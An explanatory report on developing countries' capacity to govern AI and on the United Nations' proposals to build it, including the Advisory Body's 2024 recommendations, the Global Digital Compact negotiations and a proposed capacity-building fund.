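# AI governance capacity in developing countries and the United Nations' proposals to build it

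## What governing AI requires of a state, and which states lack it

AI governance capacity is a state's ability to understand, test, regulate and buy AI systems, to enforce its rules on them, and to negotiate about them with other countries. It differs from the capacity to build AI, which takes engineers, large data sets and a great deal of compute (the processing power needed to train or run AI models), and from the capacity to use AI, which may take only a phone and an internet connection. Many governments have little governance capacity, and the shortage is worst in developing countries.

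The United Nations addressed the problem through its High-level Advisory Body on AI, 39 people who advised the Secretary-General in a personal capacity. In the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they proposed, among other things, a network of centres to share expertise and computing, and a global fund. In the month the report came out, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement annexed to a General Assembly resolution. A later resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose first assessment, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), came out in July 2026. The Assembly can pass resolutions that set up UN bodies, commission reports and fix the UN's budget, which members must pay into. But it can only recommend that a state pass an AI law, give to a voluntary fund or share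 its computers.

### One ministry and one diagnostic system

Suppose a foreign company offers the health ministry of a low-income country a diagnostic assistant for rural clinics. A nurse types or speaks a patient's symptoms in one of the country's four main languages, and the assistant suggests likely conditions and advises whether to send the patient to hospital. It runs on a general-purpose language model that the company rents from a larger developer abroad. The ministry would pay nothing for the first year.

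The ministry must first specify what it wants. It has to decide whether the assistant may name a disease or only sort urgent cases from the rest, who can overrule it, and which mistakes are tolerable. Making these decisions takes a clinician who knows the clinics and a colleague who knows what language models get wrong. The decisions also have legal consequences. The Panel found that AI built for a single diagnostic task fits within existing medical regulation, while general-purpose systems are better suited to paperwork. The specification must also cover what happens after the assistant gives its advice, since even an accurate referral is of little use if the hospital has no doctor. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can end in blindness, and the Panel credits the results to both the software and a care network already in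 place to treat the people it flagged.

The next step is testing, where an overall accuracy figure can be very misleading. If 200 of every 10,000 patients need urgent care, a program that sends everybody home is right 98% of the time. The ministry needs to know what share of urgent cases the system misses in each language. Nigatu and colleagues (2025), whose work the Panel cites, examined machine translation of medical text into low-resource languages, meaning those with little machine-readable text to train on. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, "intravenous antibiotics" came out as "intravenous insecticides", and "smallpox" as "syphilis". A system that passes tests in English could make such errors in another language without anyone at the company noticing.

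If the ministry will accept a miss rate of at most 5%, such a test needs about 60 confirmed urgent cases in each language. A system with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of getting through all 60 without a miss, so a result with no misses would give the ministry roughly 95% confidence that the system meets the standard. If the system misses one, the ministry needs a longer test. Testing four languages takes 240 cases, each worded as local patients talk and checked by a doctor. This work requires people who know both the language and the medicine, and clinical records orderly enough to draw on, but not a supercomputer.

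The contract has to keep the test result valid, because the developer abroad can replace the underlying model at any time, and the result would then no longer apply to the system in use. The ministry therefore wants notice of changes, the right to rerun its test cases, access to the system's logs, a say over where patient data go, and exit terms. A small customer may not get all of this. Its main leverage is the ability to refuse the deal, which depends on having someone at the negotiations who can explain why.

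The ministry could instead adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Patient data can then stay in the country, and the producer cannot revoke access. But the Panel warns that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, and that the producer cannot monitor how people use the model or step in. The ministry therefore takes on jobs the vendor would otherwise have done.

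After launch, clinics have to report errors and somebody has to read the reports. The Panel advises evaluating the deployed system, including its tools, users and setting, and not just the model. It also found that putting a human reviewer at the end of a process does not automatically improve outcomes, so a tired nurse who clicks "approve" may be no safeguard. The ministry must also be able to withdraw the system, which requires the legal power to suspend it and a substitute. It cannot use that power in practice if the clinics have stopped training nurses to sort patients by hand.

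The capacity to govern AI overlaps with the capacity to use it well. Both require skilled staff, data and some compute, as this example shows, and the 240 test cases could help an engineer improve the assistant as well as help an official reject it. But governing AI also requires legal authority, inspection, bargaining and the readiness to say no, which compute can't supply. The Advisory Body made a related point in 2024 when it said that a country needs a baseline of people who understand AI's capabilities and limits, whether the country has "bought, borrowed or built" the technology.

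Wealth does not guarantee governance capacity either. Most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with AI, according to the Panel, and most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Limited access is part of the problem, because government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. A ministry in a poor country could therefore be competent to judge its clinic assistant but unable to examine the underlying model, and ministries in rich countries are often in the same position.

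### Counting strategies and scoring readiness

Nobody has measured how many governments could carry out the steps above, so researchers usually count national AI strategies instead. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports, using data from Stanford University's AI Index, that 59% of UN member states had no such strategy in 2024. Among the least developed countries, a UN category of about 45 of the poorest states, the share was 84%. Roughly 79 of the 193 members therefore had a strategy, including about seven of the least developed countries. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, similarly reported in 2025 that fewer than a third of developing countries had one.

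The number of countries with AI strategies is a poor measure of governance capacity. It can overstate capacity because consultants can write a strategy in a few months for a government that employs nobody able to test a product, and many strategies are mainly plans for attracting investment. The Secretary-General noted that many countries with strategies have no clear plan for carrying them out, which he associated with the lowest of his report's five levels of AI maturity. The number can also understate capacity, since a country with no AI strategy may have a capable medicines regulator, a data protection authority and a careful procurement office, which together could handle the diagnostic assistant quite well. Some countries may be missed because they put their AI plans into a broader digital strategy, though the same report accepts either document as a starting point. The gap between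 59% and 84% probably reflects a real difference in administrative resources, but it does not show which particular governments would cope.

Readiness indices are meant to do better by combining many indicators. The best known is the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights, which ranks governments chiefly on how prepared they are to use AI in public services. A government could therefore climb the ranking by adopting AI quickly while supervising it badly. The Readiness Assessment Methodology from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, instead helps a government find gaps in its own laws, institutions and skills. The UN Development Programme also runs country assessments. These assessments can help a ministry decide whom to hire, but they are less suited to comparing states because they cover only the governments that choose to take part.

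The Panel found that standard frameworks count inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions, but omit the surrounding conditions that make those inputs work and the deliberate building of people's abilities. A more direct measure would count outcomes, namely how often a government has tested an AI system before buying it, changed the terms of a contract, or switched a system off.

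Confusion between using and governing AI affects expert opinion as well. In August 2024 the Advisory Body asked about 70 experts with relevant knowledge what made it harder for lower-income countries to use AI for their economies and development. On a five-point scale of importance, poor infrastructure scored 4.46 and lack of compute 4.44. Lack of effective domestic policy scored 3.77, and lack of international governance and standards came last at 3.71. These scores rank barriers to using AI, so they don't show that governance matters least. Compute might well rank lower if the same experts were asked what stops these countries from rejecting an unsafe system.

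### Where the compute is

The most quoted figure on compute, from the Advisory Body's 2024 report, is that developing countries hosted none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters capable of training large AI models. In a footnote the Body called this a "proxy indicator", because most such clusters lack graphics processing units, the chips on which developers train most large models, and are of limited use for advanced AI. That is hard to reconcile with describing the clusters as capable of training large AI models. The claim also holds only if China is not counted as a developing country, but a McKinsey analysis quoted elsewhere in the same report counts it as one.

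The Panel had better data two years later. Of the total computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, public and private, 75% was in the United States in 2025, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. That last tenth includes Europe, Japan and the Gulf states, so very little remains for most developing countries. The data are incomplete because companies and governments do not disclose every cluster, but hidden clusters would have to be enormous, and in unexpected places, to change the overall picture. For 2026 the Panel gives projected spending instead of capacity. The largest American cloud and technology companies are projected to make $770 billion of capital expenditure, around three times what the rest of the world spends. Some of that money builds data centres abroad, so it is a rough guide to where the computing power is located.

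Model production is similarly lopsided. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in all other countries combined produced 13.

These numbers are a much better guide to who can build frontier models than to who can govern AI. The health ministry can run its 240 cases through the vendor's ordinary interface on an office computer. To host an adapted open-weight model, it would need a modest server or rented capacity. Concentration does hurt governance by weakening a country's bargaining position, since the country often cannot withdraw from the arrangement but its supplier can. A country that depends on foreign models and cloud services may, as the Panel put it, gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

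### Languages, data and the routes open to a country

People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and optimize current models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. A map in the Panel's report scores countries by how many data sets and models exist in their best-served native language on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. Scores range from 0.02 to 0.89, and most countries are near the bottom. The scores don't measure whether these data sets and models work.

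Citing Wang and colleagues (2024), the Panel reported that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in low-resource languages than in English. The models available in 2024 are long out of date, and newer ones may do better, but the Panel also cites studies from 2025 and 2026 indicating that the gap in general performance between languages is not narrowing. Translation alone would not fix everything, because safeguards designed around one country's habits can fail to account for another's. The Panel's example is a scam in East Africa that works through mobile money platforms in local languages.

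In November 2026 the Panel returned to the subject in a brief on capacity-building. According to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the evidence shows substantial performance gaps in many under-represented languages, and safety protections are easier to bypass in some low-resource ones. The claim about safety is more careful than the one in July because it is limited to some of these languages. The remedy the Panel describes is to build evaluation sets with native speakers so that a country can check for itself how a system performs, which is close to what the imaginary ministry had to do.

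The brief also sets out three routes to AI capacity: a country can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build its own. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the choice should depend on the problem, the resources and national priorities. Some evidence supports local adaptation. In July the Panel described a health assistant in one national health app that sorted patients with 93% accuracy, against 85% for a comparable foreign product. This is a single comparison, and accuracy can hide missed emergencies. In Rwanda, health workers responded well to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, but this finding does not show whether patients' health improved. The studies that found better outcomes came from Kenya, where the tool worked in English.

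The Panel concluded that, whichever route a country takes, data and its governance have the highest reuse value and currently attract the least investment. The ministry's test set illustrates the reuse value. Its 240 cases could also test the next vendor's product, the next version of the model or a home-grown alternative, long after any server bought today had become obsolete. Health data are also very unevenly held. The Advisory Body traced around half of the leading health data sets to about a dozen organizations. For a government with a small budget, a good test set may be the cheapest form of governance capacity, and it can also help in building AI systems.

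According to Xinhua, the brief suggests that countries can avoid many of AI's risks if they develop narrow systems or adapt open models, with guardrails in place for frontier ones. This claim is less convincing, because a ministry that chooses its own software carefully still has no control over what patients use on their phones. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the Panel cites a finding that one in four chatbot conversations relates to health or wellness. Some of those people live in the ministry's country and ask questions in its languages, using systems that no official there has tested and no government contract covers.

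## The Advisory Body's 2024 report: its argument and its proposals

The UN Secretary-General convened the Advisory Body in October 2023 and gave it twelve months. Its members came from 33 countries, and the UN received more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The members held 18 "deep dives" on single subjects with more than 500 experts, received over 250 written submissions and surveyed around 350 experts about AI's risks. The final text is a majority consensus. Members affirmed broad agreement with it but did not have to endorse every point, which may be why some of the most important qualifications are in footnotes.

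### Three gaps, and a count of 118 countries

The Advisory Body concluded that international AI governance has three gaps. Most countries have no part in the main agreements (the representation gap). The agreements, and the organizations behind them, are poorly coordinated (the coordination gap). Governments often fail to turn commitments into action, partly because they lack money, skills and compute (the implementation gap).

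Technical standards are an example of poor coordination. According to the United Nations report, the main international standards bodies had adopted three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024, but they have not agreed on definitions of "fairness", "safety" or "transparency". On implementation, the Advisory Body found that existing schemes to build AI capacity were underfunded and poorly connected to one another, and that no fund existed specifically for the purpose.

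The Body measured representation by checking which countries were party to seven AI initiatives from outside the UN: the OECD's AI principles, the G20's AI principles, a ministerial declaration from the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Seven countries were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. Those 118 were 48 of the 54 countries in Africa, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 1 of 23 in Eastern Europe. None were among the 29 countries in the UN's Western group.

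The number of countries that joined every initiative, seven, means little because it could not have been higher: one of the initiatives was a G7 statement, which only G7 members could sign. The number that joined none, 118, is more reliable, although it leaves out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and regional work such as the African Union's.

But signing international AI agreements neither shows that a country can govern AI nor makes it able to. China endorsed the Bletchley declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement six months later, and neither decision changed what Chinese regulators could do. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says that many countries have the political will to govern AI but lack the skills, institutions, infrastructure and money. If all 118 countries signed every agreement, the representation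 gap would formally close, but the health ministry would still have nobody to test its diagnostic assistant.

### Why one state's weakness might matter to others

The Advisory Body argued that AI governance regimes "must span the globe to be effective". It was mainly discussing who takes part, but the reasoning also applies to capacity, because a state that signs a rule but cannot enforce it leaves much the same gap as one that never signed. Several mechanisms support the claim, some more strongly than others.

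One risk is that activity can move to wherever nobody enforces the rules. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, call this "regulatory flight". Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, compares it to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, but gives no documented case of an AI developer doing this. Moving would be hard for a company that trains frontier models, because it needs an enormous data centre, but easier for a small firm selling a chatbot or a gang using one for fraud.

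Incidents may also go unnoticed. Suppose the developer behind the ministry's assistant updates its model and the new version starts missing sepsis. If twenty countries use the model and only one collects error reports from its clinics, the other nineteen depend on that one to notice and tell them. Blomquist and colleagues compare incident monitoring to disease surveillance, which has to be worldwide because an outbreak can start anywhere and cross borders. The comparison holds for faults that appear only in certain languages or settings, but one alert agency could be enough to catch a fault that appears everywhere, provided it publishes what it finds.

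The Advisory Body also wrote in a footnote that any prohibitions, or "red lines," for AI, comparable perhaps to the ban on human cloning, would be enforceable only with global buy-in and monitoring. A single permissive country with the right equipment could break a ban for everybody. It added that any given AI system gets cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems, arguably the most important to control, get more expensive. That complicates the argument, because few countries could break a ban on building something that costs billions of dollars.

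Finally, when a few countries write the rules, they can miss risks that matter elsewhere. The Body listed subjects that some regions care about but that the main initiatives had largely left off their agendas, including access to compute, discrimination against marginalized groups and the use of AI in armed conflict. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* cites the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never operated, as an example of what can happen when a technology transfer ignores local conditions. The risk of such omissions is a good reason to give more countries a say and to build their capacity, since delegates without evidence from home have little to add.

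### Weakest links and best shots

How much a weak state matters to other countries depends on how countries' efforts combine, a question the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied for public goods in general. For an ordinary public good, the amount available to everyone is the sum of all contributions. For a weakest-link good, it is the smallest contribution. If each landowner on a low-lying island builds a stretch of dike, for example, the sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so that stretch sets everyone's protection. For a best-shot good, such as a vaccine, the amount available is the largest contribution, because everyone can benefit once one laboratory succeeds.

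In experiments on all three kinds of good, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods and most on best-shot goods. Landowners who neglect their dikes flood their own houses, whereas people who want a vaccine can wait for someone else to pay for it. If AI governance is a weakest-link good, most states have their own reasons to do their part, but some can't. A rich country would then gain more by helping the weakest states govern AI than by strengthening its own governance, which is a strong case for aid.

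Such a good is extremely hard to provide, however. If a ban held only when all 193 UN members enforced it, and each had an independent 99% chance of succeeding, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 0.99^193, or about 14%. If only two states had to succeed, it would be 0.99^2, or about 98%. For 193 states to match that figure, each could fail only about once in 9,600 attempts, which no training programme will achieve. This weakens the Advisory Body's argument, because if safety did depend on every state, no affordable amount of capacity-building would deliver it, and governments would do better to design controls that only a few states have to get right.

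The model is crude. Failures are not independent when countries buy the same products from the same vendors, and a lapse in one country rarely causes disaster everywhere. A badly tested clinic assistant, for example, mostly harms patients in the country that uses it.

Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds of public good in AI safety. They treat basic monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI as a weakest-link good, breakthroughs in making models robust as a best-shot good, and common standards for safety assessment as a good that depends on the sum of many contributions. They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good may dilute the responsibility of the leading developers and the states that host them.

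### Whether binding a few states would be enough

The main objection to the Advisory Body's argument is based on that concentration of responsibility. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) argues that frontier training depends on huge, visible data centres and scarce chips, so international governance of it can focus on 5 to 10 very large companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control. Belfield's plan also deals with developers who might move abroad, because states without a certified system for regulating frontier AI could not import advanced chips.

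The Panel's figures, which show that most compute is in the United States and China, support the premise. The Advisory Body partly conceded the point in 2024, writing that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people apply AI than most countries acting alone.

Binding two states may still be harder than the 98% above suggests, because that figure assumed that each would succeed 99% of the time, and these two are rivals. According to Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), the main players have fundamentally misaligned interests at the frontier and cannot trust one another to limit military capabilities. If each had only an even chance of keeping its word, independently of the other, the chance that both would do so would be one in four.

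Open-weight models are another difficulty. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares leading open-weight models with the first publicly available closed models to reach the same scores on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer. Even so, rules that bind only the makers of closed models control a given level of capability for only a few months. After that, anyone with enough hardware can run a comparable model in a country that doesn't regulate it, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

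This reply is also limited, because few companies can afford to train the leading open-weight models, and the front-runners on Raschka's list come from China and the United States. An agreement that bound both governments could also cover the release of weights. Open weights therefore defeat a scheme that covers only one of the two countries, or only closed models, but that does not mean all 193 states have to be good at enforcement.

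Harms that arise from local use of AI are a better reason for spreading capacity widely. A licence for frontier developers would not stop medical translation errors like those in Tigrinya, and a foreign regulator is unlikely to look for them. Yet most of the damage stays in the country concerned, which justifies helping that country for its own sake but does not show that its weakness undermines governance elsewhere. The Advisory Body's argument is strongest where people in a poorly policed territory can harm others abroad, for instance by using open-weight models for fraud or hacking, which is a real problem but a narrower one than the Body described.

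Weak states also depend on how strong states regulate AI. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations?*, a position piece from an online forum, argues that most of the developing world will lack the institutions to adapt to powerful, insecure AI systems by 2030, so incautious releases elsewhere could hurt it disproportionately. On this view, regulating its own AI companies may be the most useful thing a frontier state can do for a poor country.

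### The case for small groups

If a few states matter most, perhaps they should agree among themselves, since small groups can settle on terms that 193 governments would not accept. Philippe Metzger, who heads a large standards organization, said in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI?* that in a more fragmented world it is "much more difficult to reach consensus". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share chips with trusted partners and restrict access for adversaries. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) instead recommends coalitions of middle powers that combine complementary strengths rather than pursue an independence they cannot attain.

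The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* replies to Amodei that the risks do not stop at the coalition's borders, because a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten members and non-members alike. This shows that outsiders have a stake in the result, but not that the coalition would fail to protect them.

The Advisory Body accepted that selective groups made sense at an early stage, while governments were still experimenting. But it objected that such groups can defeat their own purposes, because compatible rules and a shared understanding of the science require countries outside the groups to take part. It also warned that the usual remedy, letting others join later, might not bring in enough countries quickly enough as AI spreads. Some groups are not open to every country. Membership of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition covering chips, compute and critical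 minerals, depends on geopolitical alignment, according to theglobal.blog's *The politics of inevitability* (2026).

*The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* gives another reason why many governments prefer the UN. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, writes that these countries have found unfair international tax and debt arrangements painful to correct, and want to avoid depending on AI rules they did not help to write. This argument about legitimacy would hold even if a handful of states could make the whole world safe alone. A universal forum can also include smaller groups. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a plan for coalitions to pursue shared priorities inside a UN framework, so that they can proceed when the full membership cannot agree.

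### What the network and the fund would do

Besides the network and the fund, the Advisory Body recommended a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a global framework for AI training data and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an agency that could inspect and enforce, so none of its proposals would compel states or companies to act.

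Recommendation 4 proposes a network of UN-affiliated centres, with at least one or two in each region, to supply expertise, compute and training data. Universities and companies could contribute through the nearest centre. The Body imagined the network as a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment that most of them could not afford alone. Centres would share time on their computers, and the proposed AI office would help match users to machines. Some of the capacity already exists, since expensive computers can sit idle, but the Body acknowledged that it is difficult to link different types of hardware and schedule demanding jobs.

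The fund proposed in Recommendation 5 would collect cash and in-kind gifts from public and private donors and distribute them, partly through the network. Companies could give compute, models, data sets or staff time. The board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies, and the fund would monitor results independently. Many of the items refer to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's 17 development aims for 2030.

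| Proposal | What it would provide | For whom | Using or governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Links between regional and global training efforts | Organizations that build AI capacity | Both |
| Network | Training in AI governance | Public officials | Governing |
| Network | Trainers, data and access to compute | Researchers and social entrepreneurs with local projects | Using |
| Network | Sandboxes, or controlled settings for trying out systems | The same researchers and entrepreneurs | Mostly using |
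| Network | Online courses | Students, young researchers, entrepreneurs and officials | Both |
| Network | Fellowships at universities or technology companies | Promising individuals | Mostly using |
| Fund | Shared compute for training and adapting models | Developers in countries without enough of it | Using |
| Fund | Sandboxes, benchmarks and testing tools | Mainly model developers | Both |
| Fund | Governance, safety and interoperability solutions | Any country | Governing |
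| Fund | Data sets, and research on combining data with models | SDG projects | Using |
| Fund | A repository of models and curated data sets | SDG projects | Using |

Only two items are wholly about governing AI, and the one in the fund is the vaguest on the list. Testing tools could help regulators as well as developers. The Body suggested that the fund might include a "governance stack" for security and safety testing, so that small users would not have to check everything themselves. But no listed item pays for inspectors, lawyers or negotiators. The health ministry could send an official on a course and get time on a shared computer, and still employ nobody to read the clinics' error reports.

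This balance may reflect what governments want. Many countries in the global South put access to AI infrastructure, data and compute ahead of writing their own regulations, according to Chatham House. *UN scientific panel warns of AI concentration but UN's vision entrenches it*, published by Tech Policy Press, criticizes UN reports for treating countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and avoiding reforms that would redistribute control. The Advisory Body hoped that wider access to infrastructure would reduce the power of a handful of technology companies, but compute donated by those same companies seems unlikely to do that.

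### The money

The Advisory Body put the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including in-kind gifts, and called the estimate indicative. The upper figure was less than 1% of private investment in AI in 2023. If the fund divided the money equally among the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives, each would get about $3 million to $8.5 million a year. That would pay for many test cases in local languages, but not for frontier models. The Body knew of one company in the global South that had spent $70 million, a fifth of the lower estimate, on a single three-month training run. It said the fund could not guarantee compute that even the richest countries struggle to obtain. The aim was to "put a floor under the AI divide", for instance by helping developers train small and medium-sized models that could advise farmers in their own language.

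The fund could reach $350 million on paper and still have little cash to hire staff if donors put high values on their in-kind gifts. A cloud company, for example, might count unused computing time at its list price.

The Body believed that no existing global fund had the scale and mandate for the job. The World Bank's Digital Development Partnership had invested $10.7 billion in more than 80 countries by the end of 2022, but it concentrated on broadband, digital public infrastructure and data. This could be a reason to add AI to an existing programme instead of starting a new fund.

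The other example was the Joint SDG Fund, which finances UN agencies' work on the development goals and does not pay governments directly or support cross-border projects. It raised $57.7 million from around 16 donors in 2023. Its digital stream opened that year and had funded one $250,000 project, with two UN agencies splitting the money equally. The fund had received $83,155 from the private sector since 2017, but nothing in 2023 or the part of 2024 for which the Body had figures.

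These figures are evidence of a gap, as the Body argued, but they also give reason to doubt that the new fund could raise enough money. To reach even its lower target, it would have to attract about six times what the Joint SDG Fund raised in 2023, in cash and in kind, and it would depend partly on companies to do so.

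## From the Global Digital Compact to a financing plan, 2024 to 2025

The General Assembly passed two non-binding resolutions on AI before the Advisory Body had finished its report. The United States led the first, resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. It encouraged states to develop regulatory and governance frameworks, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. China led the second, resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on capacity-building. It had over 140 sponsors, according to Fortune (2024), and China's ambassador called the two resolutions complementary.

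The Chinese-led UN General Assembly resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) is mostly about building and using AI. The Assembly encouraged richer states to offer training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves the owner of a technology free to refuse. The preamble mentions developing countries' part in international talks on AI governance, but the fifteen operative paragraphs, which set out the Assembly's requests, do not contain the words "governance" or "regulation". The resolution provided no money, and the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report, within existing resources, on the challenges developing countries face.

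### What became of the seven recommendations

Member states adopted the Compact by consensus on 22 September 2024, as an annex to resolution 79/1. In it they promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems. They also directly took up two of the Advisory Body's seven recommendations, committing to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance.

States scaled back the other five proposals. Instead of an AI office, they asked for a proposal for a general digital office. The office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy then became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, according to *Global Digital Compact* (2025), a brief from the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. Instead of a framework for AI training data, states asked an existing UN commission to set up a working group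 on data governance in general. They called on standards organizations to collaborate but created no standards exchange. They encouraged partnerships on AI training, data and compute, and promised to use existing UN schemes, but created no network.

In paragraph 63, states only asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. The options had to take account of the Advisory Body's proposal for a fund and complement existing UN funding mechanisms, and the Assembly would then consider them. No state promised money or agreed that there should be a fund. The *Objective 5.9* page of the UN's progress tracker lists one milestone for this paragraph, the submission of the Secretary-General's report, and marks it "Completed".

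### How the fund dropped out of the drafts

The fund started out much larger. On 25 March 2024 the Advisory Body briefed member states on ideas that included $10 billion in start-up money for a fund, as Lynch (2024) reported in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*. A week later the Swedish and Zambian ambassadors who ran the negotiations circulated the first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, with a target of $100 million at launch in 2025. They kept that sum in the first revision in May and removed it from the second on 26 June. By the third, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024), dated 11 July, they had removed the fund as well, two months before the Advisory Body published its full case for one.

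The ambassadors put the July text under a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless somebody objects by a deadline. Global Radar's *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (2024), a blog post, lists the European Union, the G77 bloc of developing countries, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia among those who objected. The fund is unlikely to have been the only problem, since both rich and poor countries were unhappy and the text covered subjects ranging from internet shutdowns to data flows. The final wording on the fund looks like a compromise. It restores the mention of the Global Fund that the July text had dropped, but adds the word "voluntary" and the condition about existing UN mechanisms.

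In a confidential paper that Lynch saw in April 2024, the United States had already called any proposals for "new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature, and preferred to strengthen existing agencies. Some of those agencies, including ITU and UNESCO, argued that they already did what the technology envoy was proposing. At a meeting on 5 April, according to the automatically generated record in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024), delegates showed interest in the fund but asked what it would add and what it would cost. The G77 and China wanted a leading role for the UN and stronger promises of practical help, including the transfer of knowledge and technology.

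Cost is a likelier explanation than dislike of new UN bodies for why the Panel and the Global Dialogue survived and the fund did not. The American paper objected to panels as well as funds, and according to South Centre, the fiercest opposition was to the new office, which also survived. Only the fund needed large amounts of new money, much of it presumably from the countries least keen on new mechanisms. The office absorbed an existing one, and in the July draft the Dialogue was to meet on the margins of other UN conferences. By July the negotiators had also dropped the first draft's requirements that the Panel report every six months and give early warnings where necessary. This is an inference from the drafts, and delegations may have had other reasons.

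Even the consensus on the final text was fragile. South Centre reports that, within months, some member states were uncomfortable about repeating the Compact's language in other UN resolutions.

### Five levels of AI maturity

The Secretary-General delivered his financing options in July 2025. The United Nations financing report sorts countries into five levels of "AI maturity", because the kind of money a country can attract depends on what it already has.

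| Level | What the country has | State of its rules | Likeliest money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, little compute, very few experts | Usually no AI strategy; data rules largely absent | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own revenue |
| 1: "AI experimenters" | Basic compute in universities or government; pilots in health, education and farming | Emerging, often fragmented | Aid, philanthropy, the country's own revenue |
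| 2: "AI ready" | Mid-sized computing centres and some start-ups | Under development, uneven between sectors | A mix of philanthropy, development banks and private partners |
| 3: "AI-enabled" | National computing platforms and wide use of AI | Working data governance; laws covering discrimination, privacy and remedies | A similar mix, with more private money |
| 4: "AI developers" | Home-grown foundation models and leading research | Laws that adapt to emerging risks | Private shares and debt |

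Private investors mostly stay away from the bottom two levels because the returns are too low for the risk. A data centre makes little money if the power keeps failing and few local firms can pay to use it, and those firms struggle to get started without computing. The Secretary-General suggests that a country begin with a little local compute and rented cloud services, then look for loans and private partners later.

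He calls the starting package "minimum irreducible AI capacity". It consists of the minimum skills, compute, data and models that a country needs to begin, together with a national AI strategy and international cooperation. He expects it to be similar in size in every country at first. It should enable a country to try out AI in public services, write informed laws and regulations, build good local data sets, train and keep skilled people, and take part in international talks on AI rules.

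Two of these five purposes, writing laws and negotiating, concern governance, and local data sets could also help with testing. The contents of the package are less encouraging, because they include training for officials but no inspectorate, testing laboratory or legal power to withdraw a product. The main new institution would be a national AI centre, which would oversee shared resources, assess what each sector needs, lead training and engage with international standards.

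The order of the levels is also a problem, because a country at level 1 is already piloting AI in its clinics while its rules are still fragmented. Laws on discrimination, privacy and remedies come only on the way to level 3. The health ministry with the diagnostic assistant could therefore reach level 1 using it every day but with no power to suspend it. The fund's annual report might miss this, because it would assess changes in AI capability and use and their effects on development, but not whether governments had become better at supervising AI.

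### The fund and the funders' platform

The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would move a group of countries from level 0 to level 1 and help some of them towards level 2. This amount is roughly in line with the Advisory Body's estimate of $350 million to $1 billion a year.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, recipient representatives and others would guide the fund's operations. Independent technical panels would assess its investments, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say without letting commercial interests dominate. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions but report its spending only in aggregate, which could make it hard to see how much it spent on servers and how much on regulators. It would close once it had met its goals.

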